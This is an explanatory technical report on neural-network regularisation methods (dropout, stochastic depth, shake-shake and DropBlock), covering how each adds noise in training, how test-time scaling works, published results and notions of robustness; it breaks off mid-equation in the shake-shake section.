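# Dropout, stochastic depth, shake-shake and DropBlock: random in training, fixed at test time

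## Random noise in training and a fixed network in use

Dropout, stochastic depth, shake-shake and DropBlock are regularisation methods, which help a neural network do well on data it was not trained on. Each method disturbs the network at random during training, usually by setting part of it to zero. The disturbance stops once training is over, so the finished network always gives the same output for the same input.

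*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout, which removes single units of the network. The other three methods came out of image recognition and act on larger pieces of the network. Stochastic depth (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2016, *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*) removes whole groups of layers. Shake-shake (Gastaldi, 2017, *Shake-Shake regularization*) blends two parallel branches in random proportions. DropBlock (Ghiasi, Lin and Le, 2018, *DropBlock*) blanks out square patches in the grids of values that a network computes from an image.

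### Networks, training and test error

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. It passes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a further constant called its bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The result, called the unit's activation, is an input to the next layer. The most common nonlinear function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, returns the total when it is positive and zero otherwise. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The toy network in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) has 42 weights and 10 biases, while Gastaldi's largest model for one small image benchmark has 26.2 million parameters.

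Image networks rely on convolutional layers, each of which slides one small set of weights across the whole picture. The layer's activations therefore form a grid, called a feature map, that keeps the picture's layout. Neighbouring values in a feature map carry much the same information, so DropBlock removes squares instead of scattered points.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the output is from the correct answer y, averaged over the training examples. The loss depends on every weight because the output does. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight w and moves the weight a small step downhill, replacing w with w − α · ∂loss/∂w, where the learning rate α sets the step size. The forward pass computes the output. The backward pass, called backpropagation, then works back from the loss through the layers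 to compute all the slopes in one sweep. In practice, each step uses only a small random selection of examples, called a mini-batch.

A low loss on the training examples doesn't show that a network will do well on new ones. Many different settings of a large network's weights can fit a limited training set almost perfectly, but Hinton and colleagues pointed out that almost all of them do worse on new data because training has tuned the units to work together only on the training data, a problem called overfitting. Generalisation is success on new examples from the same source. Researchers measure it with a test set kept out of training, and the test error is the share of that set the network gets wrong. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, the best published result for a standard feedforward network before dropout, without special tricks,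 was 160 mistakes, a test error of 1.6%. Papers in this field also often use CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, usually with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Papers on ImageNet commonly report the error on its 50,000 validation images, a second held-out set.

### Residual blocks and batch normalisation

A residual block adds its input x to the output F(x) of a group of layers, so it returns F(x) + x. The path that carries x past the layers is called the skip connection. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, proposed the design because adding layers to very deep networks was making them worse, even on the training data, so overfitting could not be the cause. On ImageNet, their plain 34-layer network had a higher error than their plain 18-layer network (28.54% against 27.94%).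 With skip connections, the 34-layer network had the lower error (25.03% against 27.88%). A block still passes x on when F(x) is set to zero, so methods that add noise can remove a block during training without disconnecting the network.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that, in training, subtracts the mini-batch mean from each activation, divides by the mini-batch standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. A photograph's output therefore depends slightly on which other photographs share its batch, and this adds noise. At test time the layer replaces the batch statistics with averages stored from training, because Ioffe and Szegedy wanted "the output to depend only on the input, deterministically". Like the four methods, batch normalisation is random in training and fixed at test time, but its layer stays in the network and continues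 to rescale activations.

### The scheme the four methods share

Let f(x; w, m) be the network with input x, weights w and mask m. The mask is a random pattern of zeros and ones, or of scaling factors, that determines what the noise affects in one pass. Training and use differ as follows.

- Training looks for the weights w that minimise the expected loss over random masks, E[loss(f(x; w, m), y)].
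- Use computes f(x; w, E[m]) once, with every random factor at its expected value.

Each mask selects a sub-network, and all the sub-networks share one set of weights. There are far too many to average over directly. The 110-layer network that Huang and colleagues used in most of their experiments has 54 residual blocks. Each block can be present or absent, so there are about 18 quadrillion sub-networks. Training instead draws one mask at a time, takes a gradient step on that sub-network alone, and relies on the draws to average out over many steps.

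Senen-Cerda and Sanders (2020), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Dropout Algorithms for Neural Networks*, showed that this reliance is sound, at least under some conditions. They proved that, for a broad class of methods that multiply weights by zeros and ones, if training confines the weights to a bounded region, the weights converge to a set of stationary points of the method's expected loss, though not necessarily to the lowest one. The theorem also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU and therefore most of the networks that people train.

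Weight scaling converts the network trained with dropout into the fixed network used at test time, but it only approximates the average output over the random masks. Suppose a unit receives +2 from one neighbour and −2 from another, and dropout keeps each neighbour with probability 0.5. The four possible masks are equally likely and give the unit totals of 0, 2, −2 and 0. ReLU turns these into 0, 2, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Weight scaling instead halves both inputs before adding them, which gives 1 − 1 = 0, and ReLU returns 0. Without the ReLU, the two results would agree. A real network has many such gaps, and only measurement can show whether they cancel or build up from layer to layer.

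*Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019) lists three equivalent ways to apply the scaling: multiplying the activations by the keep probability at test time, multiplying the weights by it at test time, or dividing the surviving activations by it during training and leaving the trained network unchanged. The keep probability p is the chance that a unit stays active in a training step, so a dropout rate of 0.2 corresponds to p = 0.8. Notation varies, and the survey uses p for the chance that a unit drops out.

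| Method | Source | What the noise disturbs | Random factor in training | What replaces it at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Hinton and colleagues | Single units | 1 with probability p, otherwise 0, independently for each unit; p = 0.5 in hidden layers | p, so at p = 0.5 the outgoing weights halve |
| Stochastic depth | Huang and colleagues | Whole residual blocks | 1 with the block's survival probability, otherwise 0; the probability falls in a straight line from 1 at the input to 0.5 at the last block | The block's survival probability |
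| Shake-shake | Gastaldi | The balance between two parallel branches of a residual block | α for one branch and 1 − α for the other, with α uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5 for each branch |
| DropBlock | Ghiasi and colleagues | Square regions of a feature map | 0 inside randomly placed squares; elsewhere a common factor above 1 that makes up for the loss | 1, so activations pass through unchanged |

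DropBlock and shake-shake fit the scheme less neatly than the table suggests. DropBlock's factors average exactly 1 across a feature map but only roughly 1 at any given position, because the dropped squares must lie inside the map and so cover its edges less often. Shake-shake departs further because Gastaldi draws new mixing factors for the backward pass, so the weight update no longer follows the slope of the loss that the forward pass produced. His comparisons suggest that most of the method's benefit comes from this mismatch, which an account based on expected loss does not explain.

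Switching the noise off after training is optional, but the convention is so settled that dos Santos and Papa (2022), in *Avoiding Overfitting*, use it to distinguish regularisation, which stops when training stops, from normalisation, which stays in the model. DropConnect, an early relative of dropout that removes individual weights, does not follow the convention. According to Labach and colleagues, at test time it approximates each unit's noisy total by a bell curve and draws a sample from that curve.

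The other methods can also use random inference, which means drawing new noise each time the trained network runs. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network several times with dropout on, takes the mean of the outputs as the prediction, and uses their spread as an indication of uncertainty. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) does the same with stochastic depth and compares the result with versions built on dropout and DropBlock. With T passes, the prediction is the average of f(x; w, m) over T fresh masks, which takes roughly T times the computation if every pass runs the whole network. The fixed network needs only one pass, and Hinton and colleagues found that this pass performed very much like an average over a large number of dropout networks.

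### Three meanings of robustness

Papers on these methods often call a network robust, but they do not all mean the same thing. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as the relative stability of a target under specific changes to a modifier. They add that a claim of robustness must specify the range of changes and how much the target may vary, because hardly anything stays perfectly stable under every change. For the four methods, the target is nearly always accuracy, but the modifier varies from paper to paper.

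In one sense, a network is robust if it keeps its accuracy when some of its units, regions or layers are missing or disturbed. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) builds on this property, since networks trained with stochastic depth tolerate skipped layers after deployment. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) pursues the same tolerance in large language models, where it would let a model run at reduced depth. Ghiasi and colleagues also use this sense when they call a model trained with DropBlock "more robust". They zeroed parts of its feature maps at inference and measured how fast its accuracy fell. They used ordinary ImageNet validation images, so the result does not directly show whether the model is robust to poor-quality or adversarial images.

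Robustness to natural shift and corruption is about changes in the input. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease in training. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the clinics had taken them in poor light. Test error does not reveal this kind of failure, because the test set normally comes from the same source as the training set. Researchers therefore damage images artificially and measure the accuracy again. According to *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024), the standard framework began with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, each applied separately. Real images often have several corruptions at once, and *Transparency Distortion Robustness for SOTA Image Segmentation Tasks* (2024) cites evidence that results on synthetic corruptions do not always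 carry over to real ones.

The remaining meaning involves an opponent who supplies adversarial inputs, which are inputs changed slightly and on purpose to make the network err, often by too little for a person to notice. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the weights and can use backpropagation to find how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs and has to probe the network by trying different inputs. Because both kinds of attacker look for the most damaging change available, a network that copes well with accidental blur and noise, such as from bad weather or a dirty lens, may still fail against a much smaller deliberate change.

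Using a fixed network matters most directly for adversarial robustness, because an altered image that fools the network once will fool it every time. If inference is random, the same image may not work again. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) studies noise at inference as a defence, and notes that adding it only at inference ruins accuracy, because the network never trained under those conditions. Ghiasi and colleagues saw much the same with DropBlock. When they zeroed parts of the feature maps at inference, a network trained without any regularisation quickly lost accuracy, while networks trained with parts of their feature maps zeroed lost less.

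## Dropout

Hinton and colleagues tested dropout on five benchmarks in 2012. The same five researchers then published *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014), which sets out the full algorithm, reports a larger set of experiments, and describes several cases in which the method helps little or has major drawbacks.

### One training step

Dropout inserts one multiplication into the forward pass, just before a unit adds up its weighted inputs. For a layer with activations y₁, y₂ and so on, the pass has three steps:

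1. Draw a factor r_j for each unit j, equal to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, independently of all the other units. Statisticians call such a factor a Bernoulli variable.
2. Multiply each activation by its factor, which gives r_j · y_j.
3. Pass the results on as usual, so that unit i in the next layer has the total z_i = Σ_j w_ij · r_j · y_j + b_i and the activation f(z_i), where f is the unit's nonlinear function.

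Each layer has its own random mask, and p, the probability of keeping a unit, can differ between layers. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues used p = 0.5 in the hidden layers and p = 0.8 at the input, where dropping a unit means setting a pixel to zero.

Suppose three units with activations 2, 4 and 1 feed one unit in the next layer through weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −1. The receiving unit has a bias of 0.5. Without dropout, its total input is 3 + 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 4.5. A mask of (1, 1, 0) drops the third unit, so the total becomes 5.5.

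The backward pass uses the same mask. If the slope of the loss with respect to that total is 0.3, backpropagation multiplies 0.3 by the input each weight received in the forward pass, so the three weights get slopes of 0.6, 1.2 and 0. This example contributes nothing to the update of the third weight. It also contributes nothing to the weights that lead into the third unit, because no slope passes back through a dropped unit. But each example in a mini-batch gets its own mask, and the update averages the slopes over the whole batch, so a weight that one example skips usually still changes because of the others.

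A network with n units that dropout can remove has 2^n sub-networks. One of the MNIST networks in the 2014 paper has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and its hidden units alone give 2^3072 sub-networks, a number with 925 digits. Training ran for a million weight updates, so almost none of the sub-networks ever receives a training step. The untrained ones can make sensible predictions only because they share their weights with the few that are trained. Bagging is a standard technique that trains many models on different random selections of the data and averages their predictions. Hinton and colleagues saw dropout as bagging taken to its limit, because each model learns from only one example and all the models have their parameters in common.

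Most of the best results in the two papers also depend on a cap on the weights. If an update makes the vector of weights entering a hidden unit longer than a set constant, training shrinks the vector back to that length. Srivastava and colleagues call this max-norm regularisation. The cap keeps weights from growing out of control, so training can start with a very high learning rate. Srivastava and colleagues recommend 10 to 100 times the rate that suits the same network without dropout, because the noise from dropout makes many of the gradients cancel out.

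### Two ways to scale

At p = 0.5, about half of a layer's units are active in any training step. When the noise is off, all of them are active, so the next layer receives larger totals than it did in training. In the example, the average total over all eight possible masks is 0.5 × (3 + 2 − 1) + 0.5 = 2.5, but the total is 4.5 with the noise off and the weights unchanged.

Either multiplying the outgoing weights by p after training or dividing the surviving activations by p during training brings the fixed network back to 2.5. With the mask (1, 1, 0) and p = 0.5, the two methods compare as follows.

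| | Multiply weights by p at test time | Divide kept activations by p in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights during training | 1.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.75, 0.25, −0.5 |
| Activations passed on in training | 2, 4, 0 | 4, 8, 0 |
| Total in training | 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5 | 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5 |
| Weights at test time | 0.75, 0.25, −0.5 | 0.75, 0.25, −0.5 |
| Activations passed on at test time | 2, 4, 1 | 2, 4, 1 |
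| Total at test time | 1.5 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 1.5 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5 |

Neither version scales the bias, since dropout never removes it. The columns agree because the second network's weights are half the size of the first's. For the networks to stay equivalent under plain gradient descent, the second has to start with weights p times as large and use a learning rate p² times as large for those weights, which is a quarter here. Srivastava and colleagues likewise state that the two methods are equivalent given suitable learning rates and starting weights in each layer.

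In PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, the dropout layer scales up the surviving activations during training. At evaluation, the layer "simply computes an identity function", according to PyTorch's *Dropout* documentation. PyTorch's p is the chance of zeroing a value rather than keeping it, so its scaling factor of 1/(1 − p) is the same as 1/p in this report's notation.

Either way, the scaled network only approximates the average over masks. The approximation was good on MNIST, where Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 randomly drawn sub-networks to match the single scaled network.

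### Gaussian noise in place of zeros

If the scaling happens in training, dropout multiplies each activation by a random factor that equals 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. The mean of this factor is p × 1/p = 1. The mean of its square is p × 1/p² = 1/p, so its variance is 1/p − 1 = (1 − p)/p. Srivastava and colleagues asked whether the zeros matter, or whether any noise with the same mean and variance would work. They replaced the factor with a draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and variance (1 − p)/p, which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.25 at p = 0.8. Because the mean is 1, the fixed network needs no scaling.

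Gaussian dropout did at least as well as ordinary dropout. Over ten random seeds, the MNIST error was 0.95 ± 0.04% with Gaussian dropout and 1.08 ± 0.04% with ordinary dropout. On CIFAR-10, the errors were 12.5% and 12.6%, respectively. Srivastava and colleagues called these results preliminary.

The comparison with Gaussian noise complicates the picture of dropout as training on sub-networks. A Gaussian factor is almost never exactly zero, so units aren't removed from the network. At p = 0.5, about 16% of the factors are negative and flip the sign of the activation, which removing units can't do. Noise in the activations therefore seems to be enough for dropout to help generalisation, even when no units are removed.

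### Co-adaptation and the analogy with sex

*제프리 힌튼* (2016), a Korean blog post, reproduces an answer on Reddit in which Hinton described how he came to the idea. In about 2004 Radford Neal suggested to him that the brain might be big because it was learning a large collection of models. Hinton thought this wasteful, since each model would have to discover the same features again, until he realised that the "models" could be different subsets of one set of neurons. Soon afterwards he asked a bank teller why the staff kept changing. The teller didn't know, and Hinton guessed it was because defrauding the bank would take cooperation between employees. He thought that removing a different random set of neurons on each example might prevent "conspiracies" in the same way. He says he tried it "rather sloppily", found it no better than keeping the squared weights small, and forgot about it for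 seven years.

The two papers present a more careful version of the argument in the bank story. Gradient descent adjusts each weight to suit the current behaviour of all the other units, so some units may come to correct the errors of others. Suppose one unit responds to the wrong strokes in a handwritten 7, and two more cancel out its error on every 7 in the training set. This arrangement, called a co-adaptation, can work perfectly on the training digits and fail on a 7 with a slightly different slant. With dropout at p = 0.5, all three units are present together in only one pass in eight, so training cannot depend on the combination. It favours features that help on their own or with a few other units that vary between passes.

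Srivastava and colleagues make the same point by saying that ten conspiracies of five people each are probably a better way to create havoc than one conspiracy of fifty. If each person independently has a 90% chance of doing their part, a conspiracy that needs all fifty people succeeds about once in 200 attempts, while one that needs all five succeeds 59% of the time.

For direct evidence, they trained two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, on MNIST, each with one hidden layer of 256 units. Without dropout, most units did not seem to detect anything meaningful on their own. With dropout at p = 0.5, they picked out edges, strokes and spots. Activations also became sparser, with the average falling from about 2.0 to about 0.7. They concluded that dropout breaks up co-adaptations, and that this is "probably the main reason" for its lower test errors. The pictures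 are weak evidence for that conclusion because they have to be judged by eye, and because the two autoencoders had similar test errors, so the cleaner features brought no visible gain in that experiment. *Understanding Dropout as an Optimization Trick* (2018) also criticises several later explanations of dropout for assuming the co-adaptation story, and proposes that part of the benefit may come from easier optimisation.

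The analogy with sex came last, in 2011, when Hinton heard the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou give a talk in Toronto on why organisms reproduce sexually. This is a puzzle because an asexual organism passes on a set of genes that already work well together, while sex breaks up such sets by taking half the genes from each parent. Papadimitriou and several colleagues had proposed that sex makes natural selection favour genes that do well in many different combinations, a property they call mixability. Hinton recognised his abandoned idea in this proposal, and this time he and his students got it to work.

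Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat tested the biological half of the analogy in simulation in *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* (2020). They define the mixability of a gene variant as the average fitness of all possible genotypes that carry it. In one version without random drift, a population of 2,000 had 16 genes with two variants each, so one generation contained about 3% of the 65,536 possible combinations. Even so, selection favoured the more mixable of two variants 59% of the time when its advantage was about 1%, and at least 98% of the time when the advantage was 8% or more. The parallel with dropout is fairly close, since dropout also tries a small random sample of combinations and relies on the result holding for the rest. However, these simulations are not evidence about neural networks. Vasylenko and colleagues say that mixability theory helped to motivate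 dropout. Hinton agrees, but says the theory revived an idea he already had.

### The results of 2012 and 2014

On MNIST, a dropout network reached an error of 1.35%, down from the earlier best of 1.60%. Switching to ReLU units lowered the error to 1.25%, and adding the max-norm cap lowered it to 1.06%. The largest network, with two hidden layers of 8,192 units, reached 0.95%. It has more than 65 million parameters, or over a thousand per training image, and ordinary training overfits badly at that ratio.

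The first of those steps isn't a clean test of dropout, because the 1.60% comes from a smaller network that other researchers had published in 2003. Srivastava and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison that changed only the regularisation and kept the network the same. Adding dropout to a penalty on the squared weights lowered the error from 1.62% to 1.25%, and adding it to the max-norm cap lowered the error from 1.35% to 1.05%, a reduction of a little over a fifth in each case. Dropout also lowered the error in all six network shapes that they trained with and without it, although they had not tuned the settings for each shape.

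The 2014 paper reports gains on every data set. In this table, SVHN is a set of house numbers from Google Street View, CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, TIMIT is a set of recorded sentences, and Reuters is a set of newswire articles to sort by topic.

| Data set | Training examples | Error without dropout | Error with dropout | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1.60% | 1.35% | 16% |
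| SVHN | about 600,000 | 3.95% | 2.55% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 14.98% | 12.61% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 43.48% | 37.20% | 14% |
| TIMIT (pretrained 4-layer network) | 1.1 million short frames | 22.7% | 19.7% | 13% |
| Reuters | about 200,000 | 31.05% | 29.62% | 5% |

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the gain on Reuters was small because the data set is large, so overfitting was not a serious problem. That can't be the whole explanation, because SVHN has three times as many training examples and shows the largest gain in the table. The size of the data presumably matters only in relation to the network and the difficulty of the task.

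On SVHN, dropout in the fully connected layers alone (those in which every unit receives input from every unit below) cut the error from 3.95% to 3.02%. Adding it to the convolutional layers cut the error further, to 2.55%. This corrected the 2012 view of Hinton and colleagues that dropout is "far less advantageous in convolutional layers", which have few weights and so less capacity to overfit. The noise was lightest near the input, where p was 0.9, with p = 0.75 in the first layers and 0.5 higher up. The proposed explanation is that noise in the lower layers keeps the fully connected layers above from overfitting.

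Dropout became famous through ImageNet, but its own contribution to the results there is hard to isolate. In 2012, on an earlier version of the competition data, a network without dropout had an error of 48.6% and one with dropout had an error of 42.4%. The network with dropout also had two more large, fully connected layers, which Hinton and colleagues left out of the other because they overfitted seriously without dropout. The result therefore shows, as they intended, that dropout makes a larger network usable. Later that year, an average of five convolutional networks with dropout won the ImageNet competition. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses on 16.4% of the test images, compared with about 26% for the best methods based on hand-designed image features. That gap measures the combined effect of the convolutional design and dropout.

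### Where it helps less, and what it costs

The keep probability p needs little tuning. In a network with three hidden layers of 2,048 units each, the MNIST test error was nearly flat for p between 0.4 and 0.8. Below that range, too few units were active, and the network did badly even on its training data. As p approached 1, dropout added less noise and the test error rose. Srivastava and colleagues partly fixed the problem at low p by widening the layers to keep the expected number of active units constant, which reduced the error at p = 0.1 from 2.7% to 1.7%. They recommend that a layer that works well with n units in an ordinary network have at least n/p units with dropout, so a layer of 1,000 units becomes 2,000 at p = 0.5.

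Training with dropout takes two to three times as long as training an ordinary network of the same architecture. The updates are noisy because each one follows the gradient of a random sub-network instead of the full network used at test time. The wider layers also add to the training time.

Dropout does not help when the data set is very small. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same network on MNIST samples of between 100 and 50,000 images. Dropout made no difference with 100 or 500 images, because the network had enough parameters to memorise them despite the noise. With more images, the gain from dropout grew, peaked, and then shrank.

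Bayesian neural networks are slower than dropout networks, but they predicted better on a genetics task with about 2,900 training examples. The task was to predict alternative splicing, the process by which cells assemble the same gene's RNA in different ways. The score, in bits, measures how much better the predictions are than guessing the average, so higher is better. An ordinary network that stopped training early scored 440, a dropout network 567 and a Bayesian network 623, so dropout achieved about 70% of the Bayesian network's improvement over the ordinary one. Both methods average over many models, but dropout treats all its sub-networks equally, while a Bayesian network weights each model by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the data. Because dropout was much faster to train and use, Srivastava and colleagues thought the lower score acceptable for large networks.

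Many language models now train on so much text that each passage is used only once. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trace the decline of dropout. The probability of keeping a unit rose from p = 0.5 in 2012 to p = 0.9 in language models of 2019 and 2020, such as BERT and T5, and the developers of LLaMA (2023) report no dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning trained three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with and without dropout, using a single pass over the text. The models without dropout predicted held-out text better and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. When they trained some of these models further on a much smaller set of questions, repeating each one, they turned dropout back on.

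## Stochastic depth and shake-shake

Dropout does little for image networks that already use batch normalisation. Huang and colleagues tried it at various rates on 110-layer residual networks and saw practically no improvement. Stochastic depth and shake-shake, which act on residual blocks, both lowered the error of such networks.

### Dropping whole blocks

Huang and colleagues wanted a network that is short during training but deep at test time. Deeper networks can represent more complicated functions, but they train slowly. The gradient, the set of slopes that backpropagation carries back from the loss, can also shrink to almost nothing before it reaches the early layers. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. Removing blocks during training shortens the gradient's path to those layers.

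Let H_{l−1} be the activations that enter block l, H_l the activations that leave it, and f_l the block's own layers, which in most of the experiments are two convolutions with batch normalisation after each and a ReLU between them. The rule in training is

H_l = ReLU(b_l · f_l(H_{l−1}) + H_{l−1}),

where b_l equals 1 with the block's survival probability p_l and 0 otherwise. With b_l = 1, this is an ordinary residual block. With b_l = 0, only ReLU(H_{l−1}) remains. The incoming activations have already passed through a ReLU, so none of them is negative, and the block hands its input on unchanged.

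The computer can skip f_l in both the forward and the backward pass, which saves time. Dropout doesn't easily save time in this way. Hayou and Ayed (2021) point out in *Regularization in ResNet with Stochastic Depth* that it still requires a matrix multiplication for every layer, as well as drawing a mask for every unit.

Huang and colleagues let the survival probability fall in a straight line from the input to the last block:

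p_l = 1 − (l/L) · (1 − p_L),

where L is the number of blocks and p_L is the survival probability of the last one. They protect the early blocks because all the later ones build on the simple features that these extract. In a network with four blocks and p_L = 0.5, the survival probabilities are 0.875, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5. They add up to 2.75, so a training pass uses 2.75 blocks on average. All four blocks are present in about 21% of passes. With p_L = 0.5 the average is always (3L − 1)/4, so the 110-layer network trains with about 40 of its 54 blocks at a time.

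At test time every block is active, and its survival probability replaces the random factor:

H_l = ReLU(p_l · f_l(H_{l−1}) + H_{l−1}).

In the four-block example, the first block adds 87.5% of its output to the skip connection and the last block adds half. As with dropout, the scaling can happen in training instead, where the last block would then add either nothing or twice its output. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Pre-training for Agricultural Disease Classification* (2026) defines stochastic depth this way, under its other common name, DropPath.

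### Accuracy and training time

Huang and colleagues used p_L = 0.5 for all their main results, which compare networks of the same design with and without stochastic depth.

| Data set | Layers | Error with all blocks present in training | Error with stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 110 | 6.41% | 5.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,202 | 6.67% | 4.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 110 | 27.76% | 24.98% |
| SVHN | 152 | 1.80% | 1.75% |
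| ImageNet | 152 | 21.78% | 21.98% |

The CIFAR-100 baseline of 27.76% comes from their table of results, but their text gives 27.22%, which would reduce the gain from 2.8 to 2.2 percentage points. The discrepancy matters less because a later replication found a larger gain. In *ShakeDrop Regularization for Deep Residual Learning* (2019), Yamada, Iwamura and colleagues trained 110-layer networks on CIFAR-100 four times without stochastic depth and four times with it, and got average errors of 27.42% and 24.07%.

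Stochastic depth let the 1,202-layer network benefit from its extra layers. Without it, that network overfitted and did worse than the 110-layer network. Stochastic depth also cut training time by about 25%, with the CIFAR-10 run falling from 20 hours 42 minutes to 15 hours 7 minutes.

Stochastic depth did not improve results on ImageNet. After 90 epochs, or passes through the training data, the error was 23.06% without it and 23.38% with it. Another 30 epochs at a lower learning rate reduced the errors to the 21.78% and 21.98% in the table. Huang and colleagues note that 120 epochs with stochastic depth take about as long as 90 without, so for equal training time the comparison would be 21.98% against 23.06%. That comparison favors stochastic depth, however, because the ordinary network improved almost as much when it was also trained for 30 more epochs at the lower learning rate. Huang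 and colleagues suggest that 152 layers may be too few for a data set as large and complicated as ImageNet. The noise may also have been too strong, since Yamada and colleagues used less noise (p_L = 0.9) with 152 layers and found a small gain on ImageNet, from 21.72% to 21.33%.

The right amount of noise depends on depth. Yamada and colleagues varied both on CIFAR-100, mostly with a single run per setting:

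| Survival probability of the last block | 20 layers | 56 layers | 110 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 31.76% | 28.39% | 27.42% |
| 0.9 | 30.48% | 26.37% | 25.28% |
| 0.7 | 30.80% | 25.18% | 23.80% |
| 0.5 | 33.53% | 26.48% | 24.07% |

At p_L = 0.5, stochastic depth lowers the 110-layer network's error by more than three points but raises the 20-layer network's error by almost two. In deep networks, a wide range of p_L values works. With 110 layers on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues got competitive results for any p_L between 0.4 and 0.8. Even at p_L = 0.2, the network matched the ordinary network's error and took 40% less time to train.

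### Easier gradient flow or useful noise

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower error: shorter networks pass stronger gradients to their early layers, and training many sub-networks of different depths acts like averaging an ensemble. If gradient flow were the only reason, stochastic depth would not help a network whose gradients were already well behaved.

They measured the average gradient at the first convolutional layer inside the residual blocks on CIFAR-10 and found it was larger with stochastic depth throughout training, especially after the cuts in learning rate. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The ordinary network may have had smaller gradients because it came close to memorising its training data sooner, which left little loss to reduce.

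Hayou and Ayed analysed the effect mathematically for very wide, untrained residual networks of a simple kind, without batch normalisation. In these networks the gradient explodes instead of vanishing, and stochastic depth slows this growth. The gradient's expected squared size doubles at every block on the way back without stochastic depth, but grows only by a factor of 1 + p_l with it, where p_l is the block's survival probability. Over 50 blocks, with every survival probability at 0.5, the total growth is 1.5^50 instead of 2^50, which is nearly two million times smaller.

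To isolate the effect of the noise, they then trained 110-layer networks with every block's output multiplied by 1/√L, which keeps the gradient from exploding with or without noise. The errors below are averages over four runs. "Equal" means that every block has the same survival probability, and "linear" means the straight-line rule.

| Average share of blocks kept | CIFAR-10, equal | CIFAR-10, linear | CIFAR-100, equal | CIFAR-100, linear |
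|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 6.37% | 6.37% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| 0.9 | 5.7% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 0.8 | 5.7% | 6.1% | 25.5% | 25.7% |
| 0.7 | 5.9% | 6.4% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.8% | 9.1% | 28.4% | 36.5% |

Light noise still helps, by about 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and one point on CIFAR-100, so gradient flow can't be the whole explanation. These gains are smaller than the 1.2 and 2.8 points that Huang and colleagues reported, but gradients may not account for the difference. The rescaled network without noise had an error of 6.37%, practically the same as the 6.41% of Huang and colleagues' ordinary network, so rescaling alone seems to have helped very little. This comparison is loose, because the two teams used different code. The 1,202-layer network's problem was overfitting, which also suggests that the noise mattered. It is still unclear how much of the original gain came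 from gradients.

Hayou and Ayed also derived an approximation for what the noise does. For their rescaled networks, the expected loss over random masks is roughly

loss of the fixed network + (1/2L) · Σ_l p_l(1 − p_l) · g_l,

where g_l is large when removing block l would change the output in a way that strongly affects the loss. Training with stochastic depth therefore penalises heavy reliance on any one block. The factor p_l(1 − p_l) is zero for a block that is always present and largest, at 0.25, for a block that is present half the time.

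This formula helps explain why results on survival probabilities disagree. Huang and colleagues found that the linear rule consistently beat equal probabilities, while equal probabilities did better in the table above. Huang and colleagues gave both rules the same p_L, so at p_L = 0.5 the linear rule kept about 75% of the blocks and the equal rule only 50%. Hayou and Ayed instead gave both rules the same average depth. In the four-block example, the linear rule's penalty factors add up to 0.78. Giving every block the average survival probability of 0.6875 raises the total to 0.86 without changing the average depth. The stronger penalty helps when most blocks are present, but when few are, the sub-networks are too shallow to do well. With only a tenth of the blocks kept, the CIFAR-10 error was 17.2%.

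Dropping whole blocks may also be more like adding smooth noise than it appears. Hayou and Ayed proved that, under certain conditions, the many small disturbances add up to Gaussian noise as the network gets deeper. In a 100-layer test network, the match was good after about 20 layers. This fits with Srivastava and colleagues' finding that Gaussian noise can replace the zeros in dropout.

### Shake-shake and its second random draw

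Shake-shake needs blocks with two parallel branches, which have the same design but separate weights. An ordinary block of this kind adds both branches to its input. Gastaldi replaced the sum with a random blend:

x_{i+1} = x_i + α_i · F(x_i, W_i⁽¹⁾) + (1 − α_i) · F(x_i, W_i⁽²⁾),

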